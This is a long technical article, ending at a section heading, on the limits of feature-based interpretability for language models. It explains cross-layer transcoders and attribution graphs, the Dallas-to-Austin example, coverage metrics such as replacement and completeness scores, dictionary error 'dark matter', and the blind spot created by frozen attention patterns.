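# The limits of feature-based interpretability: partial coverage, analysis time and artifacts

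## How a feature dictionary explains one prompt

Feature-based interpretability is a way of explaining how a large language model gets from a prompt to the next word. Researchers train a second, sparse model on the internal activity of the first. The units of this second model are called features. Most are inactive on any given input, and people can often read an active one as a concept, such as the city of Dallas. An analyst then traces how the active features combine to produce one output. The approach is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to describe a neural network's computations in terms a person can follow.

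Its best-known application dates from March 2025, when Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two papers together. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model.

### Tokens, attention and MLP layers

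A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Each token becomes a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two kinds of component, and both compute something from the vector and add the result back to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

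Attention heads move information between token positions. For each position, a head computes an attention pattern, which is a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones. It then brings in information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and writes back a fixed vector scaled by the result. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits determine the probability of each possible next token.

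### Why the neurons are poor units

MLP neurons are hard to use as units of explanation because few of them have a single meaning. A typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated properties of the input. The usual explanation is superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic's work on features in Claude 3 Sonnet, uses the word to mean that a layer of dimension n may linearly represent many more than n features.

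A layer with two neurons can represent three features if their directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. Projecting the layer's vector onto each direction measures how active that feature is. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the projections are 1, −½ and −½, and a threshold at zero removes the two false readings without changing the first. When two features are active together at strength 1, they interfere, and the projection for each of them falls to ½. The neurons correspond to the two axes of the plane. All three feature directions have a nonzero component along the horizontal axis, so that neuron is polysemantic even though each direction has one clear meaning.

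The scheme therefore depends on features being rare enough that few are active at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general theory of deep learning, says that features must be sparse and some interference must be tolerable. It infers that frequent or safety-critical features may need directions with less interference than rare ones do.

Small artificial networks exhibit superposition, but it remains a hypothesis about large models, where neurons could be polysemantic for other reasons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that rotating perpendicular feature directions also mixes meanings within each neuron, without any crowding, and that polysemantic units arise even in networks with spare capacity. Only crowding gives a reason to look for many times more features than the layer has dimensions, since a rotation alone could be addressed by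 choosing better axes. The survey also notes that superposition presupposes that a direction in the vector space represents a concept and a coefficient gives its intensity.

### From autoencoder to cross-layer transcoder

A feature dictionary is the tool for undoing superposition. The idea comes from sparse coding, which neuroscientists developed to analyse neural recordings: describe each data point as a combination of a few entries from a long list. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for this kind of analysis, give the general form. The dictionary takes a vector $h$ from one place in the model and computes

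$$z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \tilde h' = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

Each entry of $z$ is one feature's activation, and the function $f$ keeps it from going below zero. The columns of $W_{dec}$ are the directions the features write. $z$ is much longer than $h$, often 32 times or more, and training pushes most of its entries to zero on any one token. To find out what a feature stands for, an analyst looks at the texts that activate it most strongly and at the output tokens it promotes.

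A dictionary's type depends on what it has to reconstruct. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs its input vector, so it breaks a state of the model into parts but does not cover the computation that leads from one state to the next. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so it can stand in for the layer. Dunefsky and Chlenski (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that they did at least as well as SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and readability.

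Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations there are

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell x^\ell)$$

where JumpReLU returns its input above a threshold and zero below it. The reconstruction of layer $\ell$'s MLP output $y^\ell$ adds up contributions from the features of all layers so far:

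$$\hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$L = \sum_\ell \lVert \hat y^\ell - y^\ell\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W_{dec,i}^\ell\rVert\, a_i^\ell\right)$$

The squared term penalises bad reconstruction at each layer. The tanh term roughly counts active features. It is zero for an inactive feature and levels off at 1 for a strongly active one, so each active feature adds about $\lambda$ to the penalty, however strong it is. The activation is multiplied by the length of the feature's decoder vectors because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and enlarging the vectors. Neither term measures whether a person can make sense of a feature or whether the original model uses anything like it, so researchers have to check both afterwards.

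The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token (this average is called L0). The largest CLT for 18L, the same team's 18-layer research model, had 10 million features and an L0 of 88.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) shorten explanations because each feature can write to many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders, whose features each write to a single layer, produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The CLT replaced the chain with features at layer 1, although the original model may well go through the longer sequence. CLTs also take more compute to train. With the same number of features, a CLT for a model of L layers has about L/2 times as many decoder parameters as a set of per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter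 version of Google's open model Gemma 2 would take roughly 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training CLTs, still lists the compute required among its limitations. Much public work therefore relies on per-layer transcoders, and the steps below are the same for both.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how the active features, the input tokens and whatever the dictionary missed contribute to one output token on one prompt. Building the graph starts with a replacement model, in which the transcoder's reconstruction replaces each MLP output and the attention layers run as usual. This model is too inaccurate to use by itself because errors at one layer feed into the next. Even the best version for 18L chose the same next token as the original on only about half of a set of test prompts.

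The analyst builds a local replacement model for a single prompt. They first run the original model on that prompt and record the attention patterns, the denominators of the normalization steps that rescale the residual stream, and the true MLP outputs. In the replacement model, they hold the patterns and denominators fixed at the recorded values and add the remainder $y^\ell - \hat y^\ell$ to each reconstruction $\hat y^\ell$ as a constant. These remainders appear in the graph as error nodes, one for each layer and token position.

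With the error terms included, every layer receives exactly the input it had in the original run, and the final output also matches. The match holds only for this prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) stresses, because the error terms are specific to one input. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but may diverge from it elsewhere. An exact match also doesn't by itself show that the graph explains the computation, because an untrained dictionary with suitable error terms would match just as exactly, and its graph would explain nothing.

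Freezing makes the connections between features linear, meaning that the effect of one feature on another is its activation times a constant. The original transformer has three sources of nonlinearity that would prevent this, and the construction deals with each of them:

- An attention head's output at a position is a weighted sum of linear transformations of the vectors it attends to. The weights themselves depend on those vectors, through a product of two projections and a softmax, the function that turns scores into proportions. Double a vector in the original model and its weight changes as well. With the weight fixed at, say, 0.6, doubling the vector simply doubles what the head carries over from it.
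- Normalization divides the residual stream by a measure of its own size. Once that number is a constant, the division is ordinary scaling. Some versions also subtract the mean, but that is already linear. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the same construction to an image generator, recomputes the mean and freezes only the denominator.
- The MLP's neurons are nonlinear, and the transcoder takes their place. An active feature contributes its activation times a fixed vector.

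One nonlinearity remains, the threshold inside each feature. The graph's edges therefore stop at the feature's pre-activation, the number that goes into the threshold. For a source $s$ and a target $t$ the edge is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{\!\top} J_{\ell\to t}\; W_{enc,t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation. The matrix $J$ adds up every route from the source's token position to the target's, through frozen attention heads or straight along the residual stream. The weight $w$ measures how much of what $s$ writes arrives in the direction that $t$ reads. A feature's incoming edges add up to its pre-activation. As an invented example, suppose a "Dallas" feature has activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, so the edge between them is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the other incoming edges add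 up to 1, the Texas feature's pre-activation is 3, and Dallas accounts for two thirds of it. This calculation is exact as long as the same features stay active, so it doesn't cover a change large enough to push another feature over its threshold.

Edges in the graph can start at feature, token or error nodes, but they can end only at features or output logits. Nothing feeds into an error node, so a trace that reaches one ends there. Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information passed from one token to another, but not why the attention head attended where it did.

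The full graph is too big to look at, with up to millions of edges even on a short prompt. Pruning starts by taking the absolute value of every edge and rescaling the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ now stands for the resulting matrix, its square holds the strengths of all two-step paths, its cube those of all three-step paths, and the total influence of each node on each other node is

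$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

The sum ends after finitely many terms because edges only run forward through the model. The algorithm ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps those that together account for about 80% of it, then keeps the edges that carry about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and edges by a factor of five hundred. The choice of thresholds is subjective, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. On one prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes and a 95% setting left 236.

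The remaining features still need sorting by hand, because several often play the same role on a given prompt. When 18L completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three different features were active on the word "Digital", each responding to different capitalisations and contexts. For this prompt, it mattered only that the word starts with D. An analyst merges such features into a supernode and treats them as one. The grouping depends on the question. Ameisen and colleagues variously grouped features by the texts that activate them, the outputs they promote and their connections.

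The graph describes the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the analyst intervenes on the original model, changing a supernode's activity and checking whether other features and the output shift as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before they measured any effects.

The method has changed little since then. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) describes the same sequence of replacement, freezing and error correction. Since May 2025, anyone has been able to try the method on small open models, using the library and web interface that Anthropic announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

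### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might do so in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin in training. Lindsey and colleagues chose the prompt as their introductory example because the output is the same either way.

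Their graph contains a supernode for Dallas that feeds a supernode for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" feed a supernode that promotes the names of capitals in general, which they labelled "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" supernodes both feed "say Austin", which raises the logit for "Austin". This is the two-step route, and it passes through Texas although the word "Texas" is not in the prompt.

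The Texas and "say a capital" groups also raise "Austin" without passing through "say Austin", and direct positive connections from Dallas features to Austin features skip Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that genuine two-step reasoning coexists with a shortcut. This claim is more modest than the popular version of the example, in which the model works out the state first and then the capital. It also fits the rest of their findings, since they found parallel routes to one answer on almost every prompt.

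Interventions provide evidence for the Texas step. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Hanna and colleagues found a Texas supernode in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and got the same change of answer.

The pattern also holds beyond one city. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, wrote 100 prompts of this kind, half with a US state as the unspoken middle step and half with a country. They traced each prompt through the same Gemma model and had a language model group the features. It produced a supernode for the middle step in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the features were present but the grouping missed them, and in the third they were absent from the pruned graph. The test covers only one small model and a very simple kind of question,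 but it makes it unlikely that the Dallas prompt was an exception.

The diagram that readers see shows a small selection of the graph's features. A public, hand-made version of the Dallas graph for Gemma 2 contains 22 features in five supernodes. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), which uses that version as a benchmark, counts 1,182 features for the prompt at its own influence threshold, so the hand-made version keeps about one in fifty. Many of the rest probably do routine work, such as marking that the sentence states a fact. Even the features in a diagram don't fit their labels exactly. One feature in Haiku's Texas group responds to text about law and government in Texas, which has little bearing on this question.

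### The limits that Anthropic named

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the plain-language summary Anthropic published with the two papers, lists the method's limitations. Even on short, simple prompts, the method "only captures a fraction of the total computation performed by Claude". The mechanisms it reveals may include artifacts of the tools that don't reflect what happens in the model. Understanding one graph takes "a few hours of human effort", even for a prompt of tens of words.

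Coverage, analysis time and artifacts each call for different evidence. Assessing coverage means finding how much of the influence on an output runs through readable features, how much comes from error nodes, and what the method leaves out by construction. Better software or automatic labelling can shorten the analysis without making any graph more accurate. High coverage does not establish that a graph is true of the model either. Ameisen and colleagues note that a CLT with zero reconstruction error on its training data might still have learned a fundamentally different function from the original model's, and fail on unfamiliar inputs. Conversely, the Texas features can be a real step in Haiku's computation even if the graph around them misses most of what the model does.

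An artifact can be a feature that corresponds to nothing the model uses, or a connection between sound features that exists only in the replacement model. Researchers can also misread what a feature represents. Ameisen and colleagues report that they at first mislabelled features even in two-digit addition, where they could plot a feature's response to every possible problem, because they had relied on text examples alone. They thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually detects a 6 and a 9 in the final digits of the two numbers.

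## What "a fraction of the computation" means in numbers

In its summary, Anthropic gave no number for the "fraction of the total computation" that the method captures. The technical papers of March 2025 contain five measures that could be used to estimate it. Read as coverage, they range from about a quarter to almost nine tenths, because each is a share of a different quantity.

| Measure | What it is a share of | Value in March 2025 |
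|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Variation in MLP outputs that the dictionary misses | 11.5% for 18L, 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Next-token agreement | Test prompts on which the full replacement model picks the original's token | 50% for 18L |
| Replacement score | Influence on the output that runs from the prompt through features only | 0.61 for 18L, on one prompt |
| Completeness score | Input to the important nodes that comes from features or tokens | 0.80 for 18L, on the same prompt |
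| Success rate | Prompts the researchers tried | About a quarter, for Haiku |

The agreement rate and the two scores are for 18L, the small research model. For Haiku, the model in the Dallas example, Ameisen and colleagues report the reconstruction error, and Lindsey and colleagues report the success rate.

### Reconstruction error

The most direct measure of what a transcoder misses is the part of the MLP outputs it gets wrong. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, a paper on training CLTs, define the fraction of variance unexplained at layer $\ell$ as

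$$\text{FVU}^\ell = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y^\ell - \hat y^\ell\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y^\ell - \bar y^\ell\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar y^\ell$ is the layer's average output, and they average the result over all layers. Perfect reconstruction gives 0. A dictionary that returned the average output for every token would get 100%.

Ameisen and colleagues report a normalized error of this general kind. It was about 11.5% for their largest 18L dictionary, with 88 features active per token, and 21.7% for their largest Haiku dictionary, with 235. It would be wrong, for several reasons, to conclude from the second figure that the dictionary captures 78% of Haiku's computation.

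Unexplained variance is a measure of squared error. If 21.7% of the variance is missing, the missing vector is typically √0.217 ≈ 0.47 times as long as the output's usual deviation from its average. Later layers respond to the vector, not its square, so the missing part is closer to half the size of the signal than to a fifth.

Variance is also a poor guide to importance. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a high-variance direction that Braun and colleagues (2024) could overwrite, after the first token, with almost no effect on the model's output. Training a dictionary on reconstruction rewards it for representing such a direction. Conversely, a small reconstruction error may remove something the answer depends on.

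An average over layers can also hide large differences between them. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer of the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base the same number of active features, the error was roughly 5–12% in the first few layers, above 40% in layers 15 to 19, and below 4% in the last layer.

Papers also use different denominators. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) divides the error by the average squared length of the vector without first subtracting the mean. Unless the mean is zero, this gives a smaller percentage for the same error.

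### Agreement on the next token

A test closer to the model's behaviour is to run the full replacement model, without error terms or frozen attention, and compare its most likely next token with the original model's. With the largest 18L dictionary, the tokens matched on 50% of test prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues drew these prompts at random from pretraining-style text, but kept only those where 18L predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, to exclude "boring" tokens. The 50% is therefore not an estimate for ordinary text, which also includes tokens that 18L gets wrong and many easier tokens, on which agreement is probably higher.

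Agreement is hard to achieve because errors carry forward. The dictionary is soon applied to activations unlike those it was trained on, and a single bad step can change the answer. But agreement can also hide differences, since two models can pick the same token with different confidence or by different routes. A 50% agreement rate therefore doesn't mean that the replacement model performs half of the original's computation.

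Researchers used graded versions of this test on SAEs before attribution graphs existed. They inserted an SAE's reconstruction into the running model and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose. Braun and colleagues went further and trained SAEs to minimise the KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the model's predictions with and without the SAE. At the same L0, these SAEs raised the loss less than ordinary ones did. But according to the survey, the version trained on outputs alone learned different features from one random seed to the next and routed the computation differently.

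Another measure from 2024 converted the rise in loss into training compute. If inserting a dictionary makes a model predict only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute, the dictionary captures 10% on this scale. Such figures are easy to grasp, but they describe average performance over a body of text and don't show what a particular explanation leaves out.

### Replacement score and completeness score

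The two graph-based scores do locate it. Both use the influence matrix $B$ from the pruning step. Every path traced back from the output ends at either a token node or an error node. The replacement score is the share of influence that ends at tokens:

$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{tokens}} B_{\text{out},e}$$

Any path from a token to the output runs through features only, because a path cannot enter an error node.

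The completeness score is an average over nodes. For each feature, and for the output, let $f_v$ be the fraction of its input that comes from features or tokens. Each node's weight is its influence on the output, and the output itself has weight 1:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{\text{out},v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{\text{out},v}}$$

In a hypothetical graph with a single feature F, the output gets 0.8 of its input from F and 0.2 from an error node. F gets 0.75 of its input from a token and 0.25 from another error node. The only path from the token to the output goes through F and has strength 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60, which is the replacement score. The remaining 0.40 comes from the error nodes, with 0.20 reaching the output directly and 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 reaching it through F.

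For completeness, the output has weight 1 and a covered fraction of 0.8, while F has weight 0.8 and a covered fraction of 0.75. The score is

$$\frac{1\times 0.8 + 0.8\times 0.75}{1+0.8} = \frac{1.4}{1.8} \approx 0.78$$

The same graph is 60% covered when measured by the replacement score and 78% when measured by completeness, because the replacement score multiplies the covered fractions along a path and completeness averages them. The gap widens as paths get longer. In a chain of four steps with 0.8 of the input covered at each, completeness is still 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41.

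Path length probably accounts for most of the difference in replacement score between CLTs and per-layer transcoders. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which 18L completes with "telephone", the CLT had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80, while the per-layer transcoders had 0.37 and 0.78. The two therefore covered individual nodes almost equally well. On the Copenhagen analogy prompt, the average path from token to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Raising the completeness scores to those powers gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores. This is only a rough check, because it mixes two prompts and treats all paths as equally long.

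*Circuit-Diff* (2026) found the same kind of gap after changing a single stored fact in a model's weights and applying the original model's CLT to the edited version. On prompts about the edited fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, but the median completeness score fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about neighbouring facts. Presumably the edit damaged a few links that many paths run through, while most nodes kept their inputs. A graph can therefore score high on completeness and still miss the step an analyst cares about most. Training the CLT further on the edited model, using general text, did not restore the replacement score.

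The local replacement model matches the original exactly, but this does not affect either score. If the dictionary in the invented example had never learned F, F's contribution would be part of an error term. The output would still match, but both scores would drop to 0.

High scores also have limits. Because the calculation uses absolute values, inputs of +5 and −5 to the same node count as 10 units of influence even though they cancel. A feature that nobody can interpret counts as covered, and so does information carried by a frozen attention pattern that the graph doesn't explain.

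The scores also rise with the number of active features, so a replacement score means little without the L0. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) point out in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that a graph built from all of a model's MLP neurons would have a replacement score of 1.0. It would also be unreadable. Zhuo and colleagues compared four ways of training a CLT, and the one with the worst reconstruction had the second-highest replacement score. They attribute this to its 452 active features per token, against 360 or fewer for the others.

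### From the full graph to the published diagram

The scores above describe graphs before pruning, or at most with light pruning, and analysts rarely work with the full graph. To measure what pruning costs, Ameisen and colleagues recalculated the scores with the deleted nodes counted as errors. They give an example for one acronym prompt at four settings:

| Share of influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness score |
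|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 27 nodes to 55 adds 0.12 to the completeness score, while going from 137 to 236 adds only 0.04. The default is a reasonable compromise for a human reader, but 30% of the weighted input to the nodes then comes from error nodes or from features the analyst no longer sees.

Some loss can occur even before pruning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traced inputs for only the 7,500 most influential features on each prompt, because larger graphs were hard to fit in memory.

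The diagram published in a paper covers less than the pruned graph, and nobody has measured how much less. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately left these diagrams unscored because they omit necessary but "boring" parts, such as the features marking an addition prompt as a maths problem, so a low score would partly reflect that editorial choice. Lindsey and colleagues say only that, even in their successful case studies, the findings they highlight capture "a small fraction of the mechanisms of the model". That is much less coverage than 0.61 or 0.80 would suggest, and it is the estimate that applies to the findings readers remember.

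Lindsey and colleagues found that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call this difficult to quantify precisely, and the rate depends on their own judgement of what counted as satisfying. It can't be combined with other figures, such as the replacement score of 0.61, to estimate the share of the computation explained, because a prompt can count as a success while much of its graph is missing. A graph with few error nodes can also be uninformative if the interesting step was determining where the model attends.

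Partial coverage also makes it hard to interpret a negative result. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhyme words in about half of the poems they examined. For the other half, the graphs alone can't show whether Haiku didn't plan ahead or the dictionary lacked features for the planned words.

### Scores on open models since March 2025

Other groups soon calculated the same scores on open models. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, collects this work from contributors at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, CLTs again did better than per-layer transcoders, even when both had the same number of parameters.

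One experiment in the collection tested whether a replacement model that predicts better also gives a better graph. The researchers started with per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 that had skip connections, which are extra linear routes from each layer's input to its output. They put all the transcoders into the model at once and finetuned them to bring its predictions closer to the original's, while still penalising reconstruction error. KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20 and unexplained variance barely changed, from 22.6% to 23%, but the replacement score worsened from 0.723 to 0.705.

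The researchers called this surprising and suggested that reconstruction may have needed more weight in training. Another possible explanation is that training on the final output lets errors in different layers offset each other, which improves the prediction but leaves the errors in the graph.

Skip connections also reduced reconstruction error at a given sparsity but mostly did not improve the replacement score. Reconstruction error counts all of the skip connection's output, including the part that originates in earlier errors, while the replacement score counts only the part that originates in earlier features. Lower reconstruction error tends to go with a higher replacement score within one type of dictionary, but this relation does not hold across types.

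Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests on Google's Gemma 3 4B also show that the method that appears to capture more can depend on the measure. They kept only the most active MLP neurons and added a trained linear correction. This matched the model's predictions more closely than transcoders did but left more variance unexplained. In their graph comparison, some transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons at practical levels of sparsity.

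Zhuo and colleagues report the most detailed figures from 2026, for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Their method allows a fixed total of 360 active features per token, and how these are divided among the layers is learned during training. They calculated both scores on 100 prompts that the model completed correctly, excluding prompts whose next token was common, repeated or very predictable.

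| Model and dictionary | Unexplained variance | Replacement score | Completeness score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18L, CLT | 11.5% | 0.61 (one prompt) | 0.80 (one prompt) | Ameisen and colleagues |
| GPT-2, per-layer with skip connections | 22.6% | 0.72 | – | Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath |
| GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, CLTs | 20–30% | about 0.8 | about 0.95 | *CLT-Forge* |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, CLT | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 | Zhuo and colleagues |

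The Qwen dictionary leaves more than twice as much variance unexplained as the 18L one, yet its replacement score is practically the same. The CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama have roughly the same unexplained variance as Qwen's but much higher replacement scores. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) also reports replacement scores above 80% for CLTs on GPT-2. Depth may be part of the reason, since more layers allow longer paths, and the smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, the Llama model 16 and the Qwen model 36. The choice of prompts also matters, and the example graph in *CLT-Forge* uses 'The opposite of "large" is', which is easier than the prompts Zhuo and colleagues selected. With so many differences, we can't tell from the table whether coverage has improved since March 2025.

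Comparisons on the same model and prompts are more reliable, and they show modest gains. The four training methods that Zhuo and colleagues tried had replacement scores between 0.577 and 0.617 and completeness scores between 0.889 and 0.902. Their own method scored highest on both. The *CLT-Forge* team found that training directly for a high replacement score gave unstable and noisy results, so training still uses reconstruction error as a substitute.

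Enlarging the dictionary reduces unexplained variance slowly. In the Qwen experiments, doubling the number of features lowered it by about 11% of its value, and doubling the number active per token lowered it by about 9%. If the first trend continued, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features. That extrapolates far beyond the dictionaries tested, which differed in size by a factor of four. Zhuo and colleagues say that the cost of training kept them from using larger ones.

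No one appears to have published a replacement or completeness score for a 2026 frontier model. The best public evidence on how much an attribution graph covers in a production model still seems to come from Claude 3.5 Haiku, for which Anthropic reported a reconstruction error of 21.7% and useful insight on about one prompt in four.

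## What the explanation leaves out

Replacement and completeness scores measure only one kind of omission, the part of the MLP outputs that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. But an answer may be decided by where an attention head attended, or by a feature that is missing from the graph because it stayed inactive. A better dictionary would reduce the error nodes but would not show either of these.

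### What the dictionary cannot reconstruct

Ameisen and colleagues call the computation hidden in error nodes "dark matter". It exists partly because their dictionaries are too small to hold a feature for every concept the model might have learned. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing, because a feature active on one token in ten million barely lowers the average error in training. Unusual inputs are a problem too. When a request for malware was disguised with scrambled spelling, the model refused it, but the researchers could not find where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the request's tokens were error nodes.

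If missing concepts were the whole problem, larger dictionaries would gradually solve it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this before attribution graphs existed. They took SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and for Llama 3.1 8B, ran them on about 247,000 activations, and asked how much of the error a linear function of the original activation could predict. In symbols, they split the error into

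$$x - \text{SAE}(x) = Bx + n(x)$$

where $B$ is the best-fitting matrix and $n(x)$ is whatever it can't predict.

Splitting an SAE's error into linear and nonlinear parts is useful because a missing feature should leave a mostly linear error. Suppose an activation is the sum of three features in nearly perpendicular directions and the SAE has learned only two of them. The error is then roughly the third feature's contribution, and projecting the activation onto that feature's direction recovers it. No linear map can recover an error that appears only when two particular features are active together.

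A linear function of the activation explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE, and 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. The size of an SAE's error on a token is therefore easier to predict than what the SAE will miss there. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

The linear part shrank as the SAEs grew. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear part stayed at a roughly constant share of the activation's variance when the number of active features per token was held constant. In other layers it fell somewhat as the SAEs grew, but there were too few SAEs to establish the trend firmly. Allowing more features to be active reduced the nonlinear part, but that makes the explanation longer.

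The nonlinear part affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part back to an SAE's reconstruction, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of the part. They also trained new SAEs on each part separately. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on automated tests of interpretability. These modest differences support the view that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned features than the linear part, but not that it contains none.

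A better procedure for choosing which features to activate lowered the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but hardly affected the nonlinear part. The outputs of SAEs on earlier components predicted 6–10% of the total error, so a small part of an error node can be traced to readable features. These percentages are for SAEs and don't carry over to transcoders, whose errors come from mispredicting MLP outputs. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that size alone will remove the error nodes.

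Other experiments show how much the model relies on what the dictionary misses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes circuits built from SAE features, with the reconstruction error included as an extra node. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupts the model, so the readable features in such a circuit aren't enough to reproduce the model's behavior.

In early 2024, Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction damages the model's predictions more than a random change of the same size. According to Engels and colleagues, two follow-up studies did not find this extra damage when the random change was in the direction of the difference between two real activations. Plausibly, SAE errors lie in directions the model uses, while most random directions have little effect on its predictions.

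### Why attention went where it did

To compute its attention pattern, a head projects the residual stream at the attending position to a query vector, and at each earlier position to a key vector. The dot product of query and key is the attention score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. Researchers call this the QK circuit. The OV circuit (for output and value) reads information from the attended position and writes it to the attending one.

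An attribution graph with frozen attention patterns includes the effects of the OV circuits but does not explain the QK circuits. Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which this omission mattered little, but they also found many prompts on which it made their graphs "essentially useless".

The simplest example is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". In the graph, features for the word "Sally" at its first appearance connect directly to features that promote "Sally" as the next word. This is correct but explains very little, since any copied word would produce the same kind of edge. The graph doesn't show why the model copied "Sally" rather than "visiting" or "sad".

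The standard explanation is an induction head, a kind of attention head previously found in much smaller models. It attends to the token that came after the current token's previous appearance. Here the current token is "Aunt", so the head attends to "Sally", which followed the earlier "Aunt", and copies it. The mechanism lies entirely in how the head chooses which position to attend to, so none of it appears in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues concede that this could be seen as a step back from earlier methods, which did explain induction.

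A reader can guess the mechanism of induction without a graph. This is harder for the other example, a question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". The graph attributes this to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", with direct connections from the letter B in the question. It doesn't show how the model distinguished 1945 from the other two years.

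The researchers investigated further and found three features that respond to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Interventions showed that these features were crucial. The researchers conjectured that the final position attends to the option marked as correct and retrieves its letter. But the model might use another mechanism, such as tagging "B" and "1945" with a shared label and using that label to attend directly to the letter. The researchers could not tell from the graph which hypothesis was right.

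Freezing attention can also make a word look unimportant. In the acronym prompt about the National Digital Analytics Group, "National" appears to have almost no influence on the answer "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where the model attends. If so, its low score is an artifact of freezing attention.

### Attributing attention to pairs of features

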